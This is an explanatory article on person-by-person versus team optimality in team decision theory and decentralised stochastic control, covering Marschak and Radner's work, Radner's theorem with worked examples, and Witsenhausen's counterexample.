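# Person-by-person optimality in team theory and decentralised stochastic control

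## Teams, strategies and two meanings of optimal

Team theory studies how several decision makers should act when they share a goal but have different information. Economists developed it in the 1950s to study firms and other organisations, and control engineers later applied it to systems with many controllers. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, give the example of a large power grid, where the control centre at each generator has only local measurements but its settings may affect the whole grid.

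A team's plan is person-by-person optimal if no member could improve the team's expected result by changing their own part while everyone else keeps to theirs. Such a plan can still be poor, because a better one may require two members to change at once.

The concept comes from the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who set out the theory in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955). Radner published it in a journal in 1962. The control theorist Yu-Chi Ho's 1980 paper is a tutorial on existing theory, though engineers often cite it for the concept. Ho and Chu (1972) had already credited Marschak with formulating the team problem in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*.

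### What makes a group a team

Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Common interests mean that one number, the team's profit or its cost, measures success for everyone. Common beliefs mean that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the facts that nobody controls. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, calls the shared probabilities crucial but acknowledges that they prevent the theory from expressing problems caused by members' differing expectations. A team is therefore a simplified organisation, which is why Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented it as a first step.

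*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) adapts a shipyard example from Marschak and Radner and adds numbers. The yard has a new dock and an older, less efficient one. Two managers sell its ships, one in the West and one in the East. Each is offered either a high or a low price and must accept or reject the order without knowing the other's price. If the yard builds only a Western ship, it earns 11 at the high price and 9 at the low one. If it builds only an Eastern ship, it earns 19 at the high price and 1 at the low one. If both managers accept, one ship has to go into the old dock, and the yard earns 15 less than the sum of the two figures.

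So an Eastern order at the low price is worth taking if West has turned its order down and a bad mistake if West has accepted, but East cannot see what West decided.

The **information structure** of a team specifies who knows what, and when. In the shipyard, West knows the Western price and East knows the Eastern price. A **strategy** is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns what a member observes into an action. Each manager has four strategies (accept always, accept only at the high price, accept only at the low price, accept never), so the two managers have sixteen pairs to choose from.

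In general, let w stand for the uncertain state of the world, meaning everything relevant that no member controls. Member i observes yi and takes the action ui = gi(yi), where gi is that member's strategy. A loss function L gives the cost of each combination of state and actions. The team's expected cost is then

J(g1, ..., gn) = E[L(w, u1, ..., un)], with ui = gi(yi),

where E is the average over w under the shared probabilities. In the shipyard w is the pair of prices and L is the yard's profit with a minus sign in front. J takes strategies as its inputs, not actions, because the team chooses its rules before anyone has observed anything. In the standard formulation, which Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, take from the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, each member acts exactly once. A controller that acts at ten moments counts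 as ten members.

### The two definitions

A set of strategies (g1, ..., gn) is **person-by-person optimal** if, for every member i and every strategy h open to that member,

J(g1, ..., gi, ..., gn) ≤ J(g1, ..., h, ..., gn),

where h replaces gi and everything else stays as it was. It is **team-optimal**, or globally optimal, if

J(g1, ..., gn) ≤ J(h1, ..., hn)

for every set of strategies (h1, ..., hn) whatever. Older texts use other names for the weaker condition: Varaiya writes "person-by-person satisfactory", and Ho and Chu write "member-by-member optimal".

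Every team-optimal set is person-by-person optimal, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If (g1, ..., gn) is team-optimal, no other set of strategies has a lower expected cost.
2. The set (g1, ..., h, ..., gn), in which only member i has changed, is one of those other sets, so it has no lower cost either.

The converse fails, and a team of two people who observe nothing is enough to show it. With nothing to observe, a strategy is just a choice of A or B. The team's costs are:

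| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 chooses A** | 0 | 10 |
| **Member 1 chooses B** | 10 | 1 |

Suppose both members choose B, at a cost of 1. If either member alone switches to A, the cost rises to 10, so (B, B) is person-by-person optimal. It is not team-optimal, because (A, A) has a cost of 0. Moving from (B, B) to (A, A) requires both members to switch, and the person-by-person condition covers only changes by one member at a time.

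The shipyard has the same defect, though it is harder to spot. Detwarasiti and Shachter let the two prices be correlated, but for simplicity this example assumes that each price is high with probability one half, independently of the other. If West rejects everything and East accepts everything, the yard earns 19 or 1 with equal chance, 10 on average. West cannot improve on this plan alone, because with East always building, a Western ship changes the profit by 11 − 15 or 9 − 15, a loss either way. East cannot improve on it alone, because with West never building, even the low price brings in 1. Yet if West accepts everything and East accepts only at the high price, the yard earns 10 on average from the West and a further 19 − 15 = 4 half of the time, for an average of 12, the highest of the sixteen pairs of strategies. A firm using the first plan could test each manager's behaviour separately,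 find nothing wrong, and still earn 2 less on average than it could each time the managers decide.

Detwarasiti and Shachter also define conditions that lie between the two. They call a set of strategies k-stable if no change to k decisions can improve the expected result. A k-stable set is also stable against changes to fewer decisions, and stability against changes to all the decisions at once is team-optimality. In the two-by-two table, (B, B) is 1-stable but not 2-stable.

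The weaker condition is useful largely because it is much easier to check. Mahajan (2024), in *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams*, explains why, starting with a single decision maker. Someone with 2 possible actions and 10 possible observations has 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, strategies, but can find the best one by picking, for each observation, the action with the lowest expected cost given that observation. This takes only 20 evaluations. The shortcut fails with two members, because West's best response to a high price depends on East's whole strategy. It works again for West if East's strategy is fixed, and for East if West's is fixed, but a plan that passes both checks is guaranteed only to be person-by-person optimal.

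Sometimes that is enough. If a team-optimal set exists and only one set of strategies is person-by-person optimal, the two must be the same, since every team-optimal set passes the weaker test. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues give a small example in which this reasoning goes through, although they present only the answer. There are three states. Member 1 chooses up or down and can tell only whether state 1 has occurred; member 2 chooses left or right and can tell only whether state 3 has occurred. The costs are:

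| State (probability) | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In state 1, up costs less than down whatever member 2 does. In state 3, left costs less than right whatever member 1 does. Given that member 2 chooses left in state 3, down costs member 1's team less than up in that state, and it never costs more in state 2, so member 1 should choose down on learning that the state is 2 or 3. When member 2 learns that the state is 1 or 2, left then contributes 0.9 to the expected cost and right contributes 0.3, so member 2 should choose right. This leaves one pair of strategies, which is therefore team-optimal. Its expected cost is 0.3, the lowest the team could achieve even if both members knew the state exactly.

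Most teams cannot be reduced to a single candidate this easily. Radner's theorem, the main early result, covers the much larger class of static teams (defined below) whose cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in the actions and smooth enough.

### Nash equilibrium with identical payoffs

A person-by-person optimal set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every player's payoff is the team's payoff. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, define a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can benefit by changing strategy unilaterally. When payoffs are shared, this means that the team cannot benefit from one member's change. Detwarasiti and Shachter state this equivalence, and Ho and Chu call the search for a person-by-person optimal set the noncooperative version of the team problem. Game theorists use the name Hi-Lo for games like the two-by-two table, in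 which two equilibria exist and both players prefer the same one.

The identity is mathematically exact, but a team's position differs from that of players in a game. Players have their own objectives, which may conflict, and in general nobody can choose an equilibrium for all of them. Team members have no conflict and can agree on the whole set of strategies before anything happens, an ability that Ho and Chu take for granted. The agreement needs no enforcement, because a team-optimal set is itself an equilibrium and no member gains by departing from it alone. Two players who cannot talk might end up at (B, B) in the table, but a team that can talk would end up there only by planning badly. This is why Mahajan lists both person-by-person and global optimality as solution concepts for teams but sets the global optimum as the goal.

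Players in a game may need to randomise to reach an equilibrium, but a team never needs to, because a randomised plan only averages the costs of plans without randomness, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest entry. Randomising can also add further bad equilibria. In the two-by-two table, if each member independently chooses A with probability 9/19, the other's two actions have the same expected cost, so neither member can improve alone. The team's expected cost is then 100/19, about 5.3, which is worse than in either of the equilibria without randomisation.

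### Static and dynamic teams

In a **static team**, no member's observation depends on another member's action, so each yi is a function of w alone. The two managers of the shipyard form a static team. Ho and Chu point out that the members of a static team may observe and act at different times, as long as no one's action influences what another member learns. West could sell a month before East, and the team would still be static if East heard nothing of the sale.

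In a **dynamic team**, some member's observation depends on another member's action. Detwarasiti and Shachter's full example has a third member, a dock supervisor, who decides whether to move equipment from the new dock to the old one. The team is dynamic because both managers learn of this decision before they negotiate. Moving the equipment reduces the profit on each ship by 2 but cuts the penalty for building two ships from 15 to 6.

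Both definitions of optimality apply unchanged to dynamic teams, but a new kind of bad plan appears, one that is person-by-person optimal only because of a poor response to an event that never happens. With the same even odds as before, the best plan is for the supervisor to move the equipment, for West to accept every order and for East to accept only at the high price. It earns 13.5 on average. Now suppose the managers' strategies amount to selling as in the plan that earns 12 if the equipment stays, and rejecting every order if it moves. The supervisor then does best to leave the equipment alone, since moving it would bring in nothing. Neither manager can improve the result alone, because changing the rule for moved equipment has no effect while the equipment stays. The plan is therefore person-by-person optimal, although it earns only 12.

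Dynamic teams are also harder to analyse than static ones when everyone behaves sensibly. In a static team, a change in one member's strategy affects the cost only through that member's own action, whereas in a dynamic team it also changes what later members observe and therefore what they do. Ho and Chu found that even when the cost is a convex quadratic function of the actions, it is in general no longer convex in an earlier member's action once the later members' strategies are substituted into it.

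## 1955 to 1962: Marschak and Radner on when the condition suffices

Radner proved that checking one member at a time is enough when a team is static and its cost is convex and smooth in the members' actions, under some further conditions that keep the expected costs finite. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), this was the first result to connect the conditions on individual members with the best plan for the whole team.

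### The papers and the name

Marschak and Radner both worked at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics then at the University of Chicago. Radner arrived in 1951 as a research assistant and received a doctorate in mathematical statistics in 1956, according to Radner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015). Statistics shaped the theory from the start. In 1955 Marschak named the theory of statistical decisions as one stimulus for the new work on organisations, along with game theory, communication theory and the older economic theory of the firm.

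*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) contrasts Marschak's approach with the usual models of decentralised planning, in which messages go back and forth until the final decisions are as good as if one office knew everything. According to Arrow, Marschak wanted to account for the cost of information, so a team has a fixed amount of communication and its members still know different things when they act.

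The terminology took longer to settle than the concept. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) lists the three terms in Radner's 1962 article. "Person-by-person maximal" means person-by-person optimal, with "maximal" used because Radner's teams maximise a payoff instead of minimising a cost. A "stationary" set satisfies the first-order conditions, so the relevant derivatives are zero. A "Bayes" set is what later authors call team-optimal.

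Varaiya defined "person-by-person satisfactory" in print in October 1972, shortened it to "pbps" and gave Marschak and Radner's book of that year, *Economic Theory of Teams*, as the main reference. The book is therefore the most likely source of that wording. The phrase "person-by-person" may go back to 1955, since the 1962 article is the published version of Radner and Marschak's 1955 discussion paper, but this is uncertain. Even if the phrase dates only from 1962, it is eighteen years older than Ho's tutorial.

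### Radner's theorem

Suppose each member of a static team chooses a number. Write Li(w, u1, ..., un) for the derivative of the cost L with respect to member i's action, which is the rate at which the cost changes as ui increases and everything else stays put. A set of strategies is **stationary** if, for every member i and almost every observation yi,

E[Li(w, u1, ..., un) | yi] = 0, with uj = gj(yj) for every member j.

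The vertical bar means "given". Once member i has seen yi, a small change in their action does not change the expected cost, to first order.

The theorem has three conditions. They appear here as Ui states them, but with costs in place of payoffs:

1. For almost every state w, the cost L is differentiable and convex in all the actions together. Convex means that if the team mixes two sets of actions in any proportion, the cost is never more than the same mixture of the two costs.
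2. The expected cost has a lower bound, so no sequence of plans can push it towards minus infinity.
3. The expected cost J is "locally finite" at the strategies in question. It is finite there, and if some change of strategies also has a finite expected cost, then a small enough fraction of that change keeps the cost finite, whichever members make it and in whichever direction.

If a stationary set of strategies meets these conditions, it is team-optimal. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) adds that if L is also strictly convex, only one set of strategies is team-optimal.

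The proof compares the stationary set (g1, ..., gn) with any other set (h1, ..., hn) that has a finite expected cost. Let ai = gi(yi) and bi = hi(yi) be the actions the two sets prescribe in a given state.

1. A convex function never falls below its tangents. In each state, therefore, L(w, b1, ..., bn) is at least L(w, a1, ..., an) plus the sum over all members of Li(w, a1, ..., an) × (bi − ai).
2. Averaging over the states gives J(h1, ..., hn) ≥ J(g1, ..., gn) + the sum over all members of E[Li(w, a1, ..., an) × (bi − ai)].
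3. Take one member's term in that sum. Both ai and bi depend only on yi, so once yi is known the difference bi − ai is a fixed number. The term therefore equals E[(bi − ai) × E[Li(w, a1, ..., an) | yi]].
4. The inner average is zero because the set is stationary. Every member's term vanishes, which leaves J(h1, ..., hn) ≥ J(g1, ..., gn).

The other plan could differ in every member's strategy at once, so this is team-optimality. The argument works because, for a smooth cost, the first-order effect of a joint change is the sum of the first-order effects of the individual changes. If no member can gain to first order alone, they cannot gain to first order together, and convexity rules out any gain from larger changes.

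Every team-optimal set of decision rules is person-by-person optimal. Under the theorem's conditions, a person-by-person optimal set is also stationary, because otherwise some member could lower the expected cost by changing their rule slightly, and a stationary set is team-optimal. The three properties are therefore equivalent, and a team can look for a team-optimal set by solving one equation per member.

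The cost must be convex in all the actions together, and convexity in each member's own action is not enough. For example, two members who observe nothing might share the cost (u1 × u2 − 1)², which is convex in each action when the other is held fixed. At (0, 0) the cost is 1 and neither member can change it alone, because the product stays 0, but at (1, 1) the cost is 0.

The third step of the proof needs a static team because yi must be the same observation under both plans for bi − ai to be a function of yi. In a dynamic team, member 2's action under the new plan may depend on something that the old observation does not reveal. The stationarity condition averages over the old observations, so it then no longer makes the term zero.

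Local finiteness ensures that each term exists when the average is split into one term per member. A joint change by two members may have a finite expected cost even though the same change by one member alone has an infinite one, because their actions offset each other. Varaiya avoids the problem by supposing that the state has finitely many possible values, so that every average is a finite sum. Ui notes that local finiteness is hard to check outside that case, and from 1982 onwards other authors replaced it with weaker conditions.

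### A team with normal observations

Engineers met the theorem mostly in the LQG case, in which the observations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the random variables are Gaussian (normally distributed). A small example shows the whole calculation. Two members try to match an unknown quantity x with the sum of their actions, and acting is costly. Let x, v1 and v2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Member i observes yi = x + vi, which is x plus some noise, and the team's cost is

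E[(u1 + u2 − x)² + u1² + u2²].

The cost is strictly convex in the two actions, and the team is static. Differentiating with respect to u1, dividing by 2 and averaging given y1 leads to member 1's stationarity condition:

2u1 + E[u2 | y1] = E[x | y1].

Half of the variance of y1 comes from x and half from noise, so member 1's best estimate of x is y1/2. The best estimate of y2 is also y1/2, since the noise in y2 is unpredictable. Now try linear strategies, u1 = a1 × y1 and u2 = a2 × y2. Member 1 then expects member 2 to do a2 × y1/2, and the two conditions become

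2a1 + a2/2 = 1/2 and a1/2 + 2a2 = 1/2.

The solution is a1 = a2 = 1/5, so each member should take the action yi/5. This linear pair is stationary, so by the theorem it is team-optimal among all strategies, including nonlinear ones such as a rule that ignores small observations. Strict convexity means that no other pair is as good.

With general coefficients the expected cost is (a1 + a2 − 1)² + 3a1² + 3a2², which makes it easy to compare the result with other arrangements:

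| Arrangement | Actions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 1 |
| Only member 1 acts | u1 = y1/4 | 0.75 |
| Each member acts as if their own estimate of x were exact | ui = yi/6 | 0.611 |
| Team-optimal strategies | ui = yi/5 | 0.600 |
| Both members see both observations | ui = (y1 + y2)/9 | 0.556 |
| Both members know x | ui = x/3 | 0.333 |

The third row shows the natural mistake of putting an estimate of x into the rule for known x. If both members knew x, each would do x/3, so a member who estimates x as y1/2 might do y1/6. This assumes that the other member will make the same estimate and act on it. But member 1 expects y2 to be only half as large as y1, so expects only half as much help and should do somewhat more than y1/6.

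Suppose instead that the members start from doing nothing and take turns choosing the best strategy given the other's. Member 1's condition gives the best response a1 = (1 − a2)/4, and member 2's best response has the same form.

| Turn | Who changes | New coefficient | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | a1 = a2 = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Member 1 | a1 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Member 2 | a2 = 0.1875 | 0.6094 |
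| 3 | Member 1 | a1 = 0.2031 | 0.6006 |
| 4 | Member 2 | a2 = 0.1992 | 0.6000 |

Each turn reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size and reverses its sign. The members approach the team optimum although neither considers a joint change. By the theorem, they cannot get stuck elsewhere, because the optimum is the only point at which both would stop.

Ho and Chu set out the general version, in which each member observes several quantities and chooses several actions. With linear strategies, the stationarity conditions become linear equations for the coefficients, and these have exactly one solution because their matrix is positive definite. Ui separates the assumptions Radner needed for each part of this result. Suppose the cost contains a quadratic term whose coefficients form a matrix Q. If Q is constant and positive definite and all the random variables are jointly normal, the optimal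 strategies are unique and linear. If Q varies with the state, stationarity still guarantees optimality under any distribution, provided the cost's curvature stays above a fixed positive minimum. With two members, coefficients of 1 on u1² and u2², and an interaction term 2s × u1 × u2, this means that s may vary with the state but must stay between −1 and 1, at least a fixed distance from both.

Mahajan (2014), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, reduces the method to a similar procedure, but warns that when a team has infinitely many members, person-by-person optimality no longer implies global optimality.

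### Costs with kinks

A convex cost that is not differentiable can defeat the theorem completely. Let two members who observe nothing choose numbers u1 and u2 at a cost of

2|u1 − u2| + |u1 + u2 − 2|.

The members incur a cost if their actions differ or do not sum to 2. The cost is jointly convex in the two actions, and its minimum is 0, at (1, 1).

Now suppose that both choose the same number c, at a cost of 2|c − 1|. If member 1 moves away from c by d, the disagreement adds 2|d| to the cost, while the total gets closer to 2 by at most |d|, so the cost rises by at least |d|. The same holds for member 2, so every pair (c, c) is person-by-person optimal. At (100, 100) the cost is 198, and neither member can reduce it alone. The cost of such a plan can be arbitrarily large, because c can be any number.

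At (0, 0) the cost is 2. If member 1 alone moves to 0.5, the cost rises to 2.5, but if both members move to 0.5, it falls to 1. The cost has a kink along the line where the actions are equal, so the effect of a joint change there is not the sum of the effects of the separate changes. Each separate change moves the team off the line and incurs the penalty for disagreement, which a joint change along the line avoids.

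Rounding off the kink restores the theorem, but a team that changes one member's decision at a time still improves very slowly. The square root of t² + 0.0001 is smooth and differs from |t| by at most 0.01. If it replaces each absolute value |t|, the only person-by-person optimal pair is (1, 1). At (0, 0) the expected cost is about 2.02, and the best that member 1 can do alone is to move to about 0.006, which saves less than 0.003. Member 2 can then go about 0.006 further, and so on, so the team needs roughly 170 turns to get near (1, 1). In practice a manager who tested one change at a time would conclude that the plan could not be improved.

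Radner had a method for costs made of flat pieces before the theorem reached a journal. In *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper of 1957 that *Management Science* published in 1959, Radner showed by example how to find the optimal strategies with linear programming, a technique for minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Applied to the example above, the idea is to bring in two extra variables, p for the disagreement and q for the miss, and to minimise 2p + q subject to

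- p ≥ u1 − u2 and p ≥ u2 − u1,
- q ≥ u1 + u2 − 2 and q ≥ 2 − u1 − u2.

At the minimum, p and q equal the two absolute values. When the members observe something, the program has one action variable for each possible observation of each member, and one copy of p and q for each state, weighted by that state's probability. If each of two members has ten possible observations and all hundred combinations can occur, the program has 20 variables for actions and 200 for p and q.

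Linear programming treats both members' actions as variables in the same problem, so it can change both at once and does not get stuck at (0, 0). If the cost is convex, a plan that no small joint change can improve is optimal, even if the cost has kinks. Radner's theorem needs differentiability only to show that if no change by a single member improves the plan, no joint change does either.

Kinks arise in ordinary economic problems. In Arrow's 1982 example, each of several managers holds a random amount of a different resource and knows only that amount. A unit of the joint product takes one unit of every resource, so output equals the smallest amount that any manager sends. Each unit a manager keeps back goes to another use, where it is worth a fixed fraction of a unit of output. These fractions add up to less than 1, so joint production is worthwhile if everyone contributes.

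Arrow begins with person-by-person reasoning: he holds the other managers' decisions fixed and asks whether manager 1 should send a little more. The extra unit raises output only if everyone else is sending more than manager 1, so its expected gain is the probability of that event minus the unit's value in the other use. This probability falls as the amount rises, so manager 1 should send everything up to some cap and keep the rest. The same holds for every manager. Arrow then shows that the caps should be equal, because a cap above the others' only wastes resources.

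This leaves one number to choose, and person-by-person optimality does not determine it. Suppose two managers each have an amount drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each unit is worth 0.25 in its other use. If manager 2 has a cap of c, manager 1's marginal gain from sending more than t is (1 − t) − 0.25 when t is below c, and −0.25 when t is above it. For any c up to 0.75, manager 1's best cap is therefore also c. Every common cap from 0 to 0.75 is person-by-person optimal, including 0, at which the joint product is never made because neither manager expects the other to contribute.

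Raising the cap for both managers increases output if both have more than c, which has probability (1 − c)². It costs 0.25 for each manager with more than c, or 0.5 × (1 − c) on average. The expected gain and cost balance at c = 0.5. The team then earns 0.354 on average, compared with 0.25 at a cap of 0 and 0.344 at a cap of 0.75.

The randomness in this example does not smooth out the kink, because at a cap of 0.5 both managers have more than the cap a quarter of the time, and then they send exactly the same amount. The proof of Radner's theorem needs a derivative only at the actions the members take, so a kink that they hit with probability zero does not affect the proof. The theorem does not cover teams that must choose from a finite list of actions, because there are no derivatives in that case. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved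 that finding the best strategies is NP-hard in the general case, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

### The book and the value of information

Marschak and Radner circulated a draft of *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* in October 1958 and one of *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 3* in December, fourteen years before Yale University Press published the whole book. In Ui's summary, they argued that some interesting aspects of organisations come mainly from differences in what people do and what they know, so a theory can leave out differences in what they want.

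Economists mostly wanted the theorem for working out what a better information structure would be worth, which a team can do once it can calculate its best strategies for a given structure. In the two-member example, sharing the observations lowers the cost from 0.600 to 0.556, so the means to share them is worth up to 0.044 to the team. In the 1972 survey, Varaiya called the results on optimal rules for static teams "of mild interest only" and thought it more promising to treat the information structure as something to choose. Varaiya also doubted that teams would save effort, since finding the best rules for several members seemed to take considerably more computation than finding them for one. By Varaiya's count, people regularly cited only two applied papers, on airline reservations and on a sales organisation. Kriebel's *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning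 Decisions* (1968) had by then also applied quadratic teams to planning.

Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) best illustrates what the method could do. A resource manager divides a scarce input among n enterprises, whose managers each make a local decision, such as which technique to use. Each enterprise manager knows the local conditions, and the resource manager knows the total supply. Output is a quadratic function of the input and the local decision, so one can calculate the optimal strategies under four arrangements: no communication, one exchange of a price and demands, full reports from the enterprises to the resource manager, and complete communication among everyone.

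Full reports are worth no more than the single exchange. Each enterprise manager knows how productive the input is and how productive the local decision is, but the resource manager needs only one combination of the two, the value of the input once the enterprise has adjusted its local decision, and the demand message conveys it. Complete communication is better because the enterprise managers then know how much input they will get before they decide. This advantage stays below a fixed bound however many enterprises there are, while the value of communicating at all grows at least in proportion to their number.

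Suppose that the total supply is known in advance, that all the enterprises count equally, and that the coefficient q, which measures how strongly the input and the local decision interact, is one half. The exchange then achieves 86 per cent of the value of complete communication with two enterprises and 99.7 per cent with a hundred. Groves and Radner also found that the managers' optimal decisions do not maximise their enterprises' profits at any common price, so a market alone would not lead to those decisions. The managers have to follow the team's rules because they share its goal.

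Economists used team theory less in the following decade, when they preferred models of organisations in which people have conflicting interests. Radner's theorem nevertheless applies to some of those models. Başar and Ho used it in 1974 for two-player games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed observations. Ui extended it to potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Such a game has the same Nash equilibria as a team whose common payoff is the potential. If the potential is concave (the counterpart of convex when the aim is to maximise) and the other conditions hold, every equilibrium maximises it.

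Maximising the potential need not be good for the players. In Ui's example, the members of a firm share its revenue equally but pay the costs of their own effort. If two members choose efforts a1 and a2, revenue is 4 × (a1 + a2), and each member's effort costs its square. Member i then receives 2 × (a1 + a2) − ai², so each chooses an effort of 1, and the firm earns 8 − 2 = 6 after costs. These efforts maximise the potential, 2 × (a1 + a2) − a1² − a2², so they would be optimal for a team with that goal. But the firm would earn 16 − 8 = 8 if both members chose an effort of 2.

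## 1968 to 1971: Witsenhausen's counterexample

Radner's theorem covers static teams, but in most control problems one controller's action changes what the next controller measures. With a single controller that remembers all its measurements, the best strategy is still linear if the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* showed that this result does not extend to several controllers who share a cost, although engineers had reason to expect that it would. In his problem two members each act once, and a nonlinear plan can beat every linear one. The problem also has several linear plans that neither member can improve alone, all of them far from the best.

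### The problem

Let x0 be a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Member 1 sees x0 exactly and moves it to x1, which costs k² × (x1 − x0)². Member 2 sees y = x1 + v, where v is independent normal noise with variance 1, and chooses a number u2 as an estimate of x1. The team then pays the squared error, so its expected cost is

J = k² × E[(x1 − x0)²] + E[(x1 − u2)²].

In control terms, x0 is the state of a system that the team wants to bring to zero. Member 1 moves the state from x0 to x1, member 2 subtracts u2 from it, and the second term measures how far the final state is from zero. Member 1 knows the state but is penalised for moving it, whereas member 2 acts without penalty but has only a noisy measurement.

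The team is dynamic because y depends on x1. Its information structure is **nonclassical**, which means that an action affects what a member sees without that member knowing what the action was based on. Here, member 1's action changes what member 2 sees, but member 2 does not know x0. If member 2 did know x0, the team's cost would be zero, since member 1 could leave the state alone and member 2 could cancel it exactly. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove the same for longer chains of members when only the final state counts.

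Most later work uses the test case k = 0.2 and s = 5. Then k² × s² = 1, so if member 1 always moves the state to zero, the team's expected loss is 1. If member 1 does nothing, member 2's best estimate has an expected squared error of 25/26, or about 0.962.

### Three linear plans that no member can improve alone

Suppose member 1 uses x1 = a × x0 and member 2 uses u2 = b × y. Each rule can be the best answer to the other among all strategies, nonlinear ones included:

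1. If member 1's rule is linear, x1 and y are jointly normal. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then linear in y, with b = a²s² / (1 + a²s²).
2. If member 2's rule is linear, member 1 can work out the cost of each x1 after averaging over the noise. It is k² × (x1 − x0)² + (1 − b)² × x1² + b². For a given x0 this is a convex quadratic in x1, and its minimum is at x1 = k² × x0 / (k² + (1 − b)²), which is again a fixed multiple of x0.

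A pair (a, b) that satisfies both conditions is person-by-person optimal. Combining them gives one equation for a:

k² × (1 − a) = a / (1 + a²s²)².

At k = 0.2 and s = 5 this equation has three solutions. Two of them are (5 ± √21)/10, or about 0.958 and 0.042. The third is about 0.303.

The cost of a linear pair becomes easier to read if c stands for 1 − b, the share of x1 that member 2 leaves uncancelled. In the test case,

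J = (1 − a)² + (1 − c)² + 25a²c².

The first term is the penalty for member 1's cancelling, the second is the noise that member 2 adds by cancelling, and the third is the part of the state that neither cancels. The formula is symmetric in a and c. The solution a = 0.958 has c = 0.042, so member 2 does nearly all the cancelling. At a = 0.042 the roles are swapped. At a = 0.303 each member does about 70 per cent of what complete cancellation would take.

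The table compares these plans with some others. In every row member 2 uses the best estimate for member 1's rule.

| Member 1's rule | Cost of moving | Member 2's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = x0 | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| x1 = 0.958 × x0 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| x1 = 0.303 × x0 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 1.182 |
| x1 = 0.042 × x0 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| x1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 5 if x0 is positive, −5 if negative | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
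| x1 = 4 if x0 is positive, −4 if negative | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

The two better linear plans both have a cost of exactly 0.96, the lowest of any linear plan. This is only slightly better than having member 1 do nothing. The third linear plan is worse than having member 1 do nothing, yet neither member can improve it alone.

The sixth row is Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule. Member 1 looks only at the sign of x0 and moves the state to 5 or −5. Member 2 then has to distinguish two values that are ten noise standard deviations apart, and almost never gets it wrong. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed the costs as 0.96 for the best linear plan and 0.40425320 for Witsenhausen's rule. Moving the state to 4 or −4 is better, because the shorter moves lower the cost by more than the extra mistakes raise it.

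Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that the best linear plan can be worse than a nonlinear one by an arbitrarily large factor. When k = 0.01 and s = 100, for example, the best linear plan has a cost of 0.9999. If member 1 instead rounds x0 to the nearest multiple of 12, the average squared move is about 12, which contributes 0.0012 to the cost. Member 2 rounds y in the same way and picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds 6 in either direction, which happens about twice in a billion cases. The cost of the linear plan is therefore more than 800 times as high.

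### Where Radner's argument fails

The cost is a convex quadratic function of the actions x1 and u2, as Radner's theorem requires, but it is not a convex function of the strategies. Member 2 applies the rule b to an observation that contains a × x0, so the two rules are multiplied together and the cost formula above contains the fourth-degree term 25a²c².

Averaging the two good linear plans shows that the expected cost is not convex in the strategies. The plans have a = b = 0.958 and a = b = 0.042, so their average is a = b = 0.5. If the expected cost were convex, the averaged plan would have an expected cost of at most 0.96. Its expected cost is 2.0625, because each member does half of a job that one of them should do almost completely.

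The third step of Radner's proof also fails, because it requires a static team and here a new rule for member 1 changes what member 2 observes.

Even a small joint change lowers the cost of the plan with a = 0.303. Raising either a or b alone by 0.05 increases the cost from 1.182 to 1.191, but raising both by 0.05 lowers it to 1.176. The plan is a saddle point because it minimises the cost when either member changes alone, but not when both change together.

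The method of taking turns, which worked for the two-member static team, therefore fails here. The best response to a linear rule is always linear, so members who start with linear rules keep them. If member 1's a starts slightly above 0.303, taking turns leads to 0.958, and if it starts slightly below, to 0.042. The cost is 0.96 in both cases, and the team never reaches the rule with a cost of 0.40.

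Starting from a nonlinear rule lowers the cost, but improving the members' rules in turn can still stop short of the optimum. Witsenhausen's rule is not itself person-by-person optimal. If member 2 keeps using the best estimate for that rule, member 1 can do better than moving every positive x0 to exactly 5 by moving it to about 4.81 + 0.038 × x0, which is slightly nearer its original value. This lowers the cost from 0.404 to about 0.389. Further turns bring the two values closer to 4 and −4, and the cost settles at about 0.35, where the members have reached another person-by-person optimal plan. A plan with more than two values would have a lower cost, but neither member can introduce a new value alone, because member 1 gains nothing by moving states to a value that member 2's estimate does not allow for, and member 2 has no reason to allow for a value that the state never takes.

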